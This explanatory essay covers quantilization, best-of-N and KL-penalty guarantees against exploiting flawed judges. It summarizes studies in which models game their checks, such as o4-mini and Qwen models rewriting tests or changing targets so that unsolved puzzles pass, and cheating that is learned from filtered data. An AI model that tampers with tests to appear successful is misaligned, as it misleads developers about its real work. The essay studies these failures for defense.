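Σ filtered(y) · harm(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ base(y) · harm(y)

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design for safer AI agents on this inequality. A quantilizer picks a random action from the top fraction q of some trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as choosing from the whole trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

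Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. All the harm might come from a single output, so the guarantee requires a cap of 1/q on every output's weight. Under that cap, a developer maximizes the expected score by giving the highest-scoring outputs the full weight until their probabilities add up to 1. *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends the approach for cases where developers know a safe policy but know nothing about the costs except that they can't be negative.

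The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If a tenth of the base model's answers are harmful and the judge scores them highest, the top tenth is entirely harmful. *When to use quantilization* argues that human behavior is a trustworthy base because people may forget to penalize some failures, but shouldn't overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. This argument gives less reason to trust a model trained on web text.

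Best-of-N has a similar cap. An output can't win unless it is among the N samples, so selection makes it at most N times as likely. The KL divergence also has a limit. If the judge never gives tied scores, let u be the fraction of base outputs that score below a given output. All N − 1 other samples must score lower for that output to win, so its weight is N · u^(N−1). The average of log u among the winners is −1/N, which gives

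KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

With ties, this is an upper bound. For N = 100, it is about 3.6. In the medical example, best-of-100 gives a fake answer about 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

Repeating selection quickly weakens the cap because the weights multiply. After two rounds that each keep the top 1%, an output can be 10,000 times as common as before, so fake answers that began as one in 10,000 outputs can end up as all of them. Resampling and filtering again also helps filters catch up with reinforcement learning, so developers who repeat selection for better performance lose some of its protection against the judge's mistakes.

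The cap multiplies in the same way when an agent makes many decisions. If it chooses from the top tenth of actions 20 times in a row, the cap for the whole sequence is 10²⁰. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the resulting policy.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

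A KL penalty limits the average log weight, so it can still leave a few outputs with very large weights. A filter that keeps the top tenth of the medical answers has a KL divergence of 2.3. A reward tilt with the same divergence, at β of about 0.21, produces fake answers 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as the filter. Its average true score is −0.17, compared with 0.99 for the filter.

A limit on the KL divergence still guarantees something. Sorting answers into "fake" and "not fake" can't increase the divergence between two distributions. If the share of fake answers goes from p to s, therefore,

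s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

At a KL divergence of 2.3, fake answers that start at one in 10,000 can reach at most 32%, and those that start at one in a million can reach at most 20%. The filter's cap limits them to 0.1% and 0.001%, respectively. A KL limit therefore protects poorly against rare disasters. Gao and colleagues also warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. In their experiments, a KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on the settings.

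The penalty does have an advantage in long training. If it measures distance from the original model, it applies to the total movement over all updates, whereas the caps from separate rounds of filtering multiply. Developers who filter repeatedly would need to compare each new model with the original, not just the previous one, to get similar protection.

### Cheating examples in the training data

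Models can also exploit exact checkers that test only part of what developers want. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. One incomplete checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pass trivially by citing more features than necessary, in one case eight when only three mattered. Three of the four kinds of gap in the checkers caused problems, but the fourth did no harm, so a gap doesn't always lead to reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task).

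*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how reward hacking spreads from data to reinforcement learning. A model must combine a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test. The model can solve the puzzle, or it can change the target or rewrite the test so that everything passes. The training reward depends on the test, while the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

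OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 example solutions. The researchers followed common practice and kept only those that passed the test, which left 15,599. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated by rewriting the test when it couldn't find a solution. The filter kept them because it relied on the test that o4-mini had disabled.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them. After fine-tuning on the 15,599 examples, it still almost never cheated, so a check at that point would have found little cheating. By the end of reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96% of puzzles. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated.

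Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. The more cheats the data contained, the earlier hacking started during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B ended with a cheating rate of about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats, and around 50% when 10% or 20% were.

The examples also taught a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat on its own, changed the target instead. The cheating then spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%.

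The researchers compared several remedies on this model. Removing every cheat before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model correctly solved about 78% of puzzles, the most of any remedy. Penalizing cheats during reinforcement learning brought cheating below 20% and let the model keep improving at real solutions. The penalty took only 0.25 to 0.75 off a cheat's reward of 1, so a cheat still earned more than a failed attempt. Larger penalties worked better, and on HumanEval they lowered the hacking rate from 38% to 15%.

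Instructions in the prompt worked less well. A strict ban on tampering stopped the cheating, but the model also stopped solving puzzles. With a milder ban, it solved only about 40%. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which they told the model to use the loophole during training and dropped that instruction afterward. This nearly eliminated cheating in later use, but the model solved few puzzles early in training, and its solve rate only partly recovered.

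Cleaning the data requires checking every example correctly once, while the penalty requires running a detector throughout training. The detector can be much simpler than a full check of the solution. In this environment, it only has to flag changes to the files.

The success of clean data here supports using a better judge more than it supports selection itself. The original data had also passed a filter, and the improvement came from replacing the faulty test with a correct one. Clean data probably wouldn't stop the two models that learned to cheat without any examples, so developers would still need a penalty or a test that the model can't edit. The experiment also covers only obvious cheating within a single response.

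### Correct answers that still taught cheating

Removing every cheat from the data may not be enough if the rest of each example carries traces of cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the test cases was wrong. The model could pass that case only by adding a special exception to an otherwise correct program. The prompt told it to pass the tests even if that required an exception, and it added one 28% of the time.

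The researchers then sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, removed any responses that still cheated, and inspected the data by hand. This left 146 examples. They removed the instruction to pass the tests by any means from the prompts, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, and tested it on new problems of the same kind. The model cheated significantly more often than before training. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompt, the same honest responses made the model cheat less.

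The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the final program. This reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, included a stated intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In some examples, the model considered a special exception before writing an honest program. A response contains evidence of the prompt it was written under, and a filter that checks only the final program leaves much of that evidence in place.

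Hidden signals that work only between copies of the same model can't explain the whole effect, because the data also increased cheating in GPT-4o. The data reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, but by less than when the original instruction stayed in the prompt. Readers of the post suggested training on the final programs alone, which would show how much the reasoning matters. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable but hadn't done it. They tested only one kind of task, and they don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat.

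The result exposes a gap in the quantilizer argument, because the cap only limits how often an output appears in the filtered data. If the data contain no cheats, a model that reproduced their distribution exactly would never cheat. But a real model also generalizes from the reasoning in the data, and here it cheated more after training, even though the data contained no cheats.

Developers can also use the effect in reverse. In later work, Azarbal and others generated responses with prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trained the model on those responses with prompts more tolerant of it.

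### Who does the searching?

Imitation gives some protection against exploiting the judge's mistakes because the model never searches for outputs that the judge scores highly. A fixed pool of samples will rarely contain a one-in-a-million output that exploits a mistake, while reinforcement learning can reach one gradually if the judge rewards each step toward it.

But selecting data also involves search, which can exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Countdown-Code*, o4-mini found the loophole, solutions that used it passed the filter, and the student model only had to imitate them. Developers also search when they try many filters or datasets. If they train 100 models on differently selected data and release the one their judge scores highest, they are running best-of-100 on whole models, which favors models that exploit the judge.

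Keeping the judge outside the model makes its mistakes easier to correct. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that training a model without preferences and applying them afterward is often better, because objectives change and RLHF can amplify an error in the reward. Developers can replace the judge in a best-of-N system without retraining the model. But best-of-N can still exploit the judge's mistakes. Gao and colleagues saw over-optimization with it even though it never changes the model's parameters.

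With either method, developers have to find the judge's mistakes, and they can't do that from the training records alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the samples, verdicts and gradients from reinforcement learning with a checker can't show which accepted answers are actually correct. A filter's records can't show this either, because they also contain only the judge's verdicts.

Checking ordinary outputs by hand isn't much better. In the medical example, experts who review 500 answers from the base model have a 95% chance of seeing no fake ones, but if they review 500 from the top 1%, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, turn this idea into a method called envelope sampling. Experts label outputs that the model would produce after optimization against the current judge, with extra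 weight on the rarer ones. Developers then use the labels to correct the judge before the real training starts.

In a simplified case where each label corrects only one output, rarer bad outputs require more labels when sampling from the base model, but not when sampling from the envelope. The method also reduced reward hacking in tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, while correcting the judge with ordinary samples did not. The theory assumes the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify.

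Collecting new judgments during training serves the same purpose. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k stages, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, raises the final gold score by b · d · log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the stages' distances add up. Fresh comparisons let people see the answers that selection has made common, including fake ones that were too rare to find at the start, but they don't help with ordinary noise in the judge.
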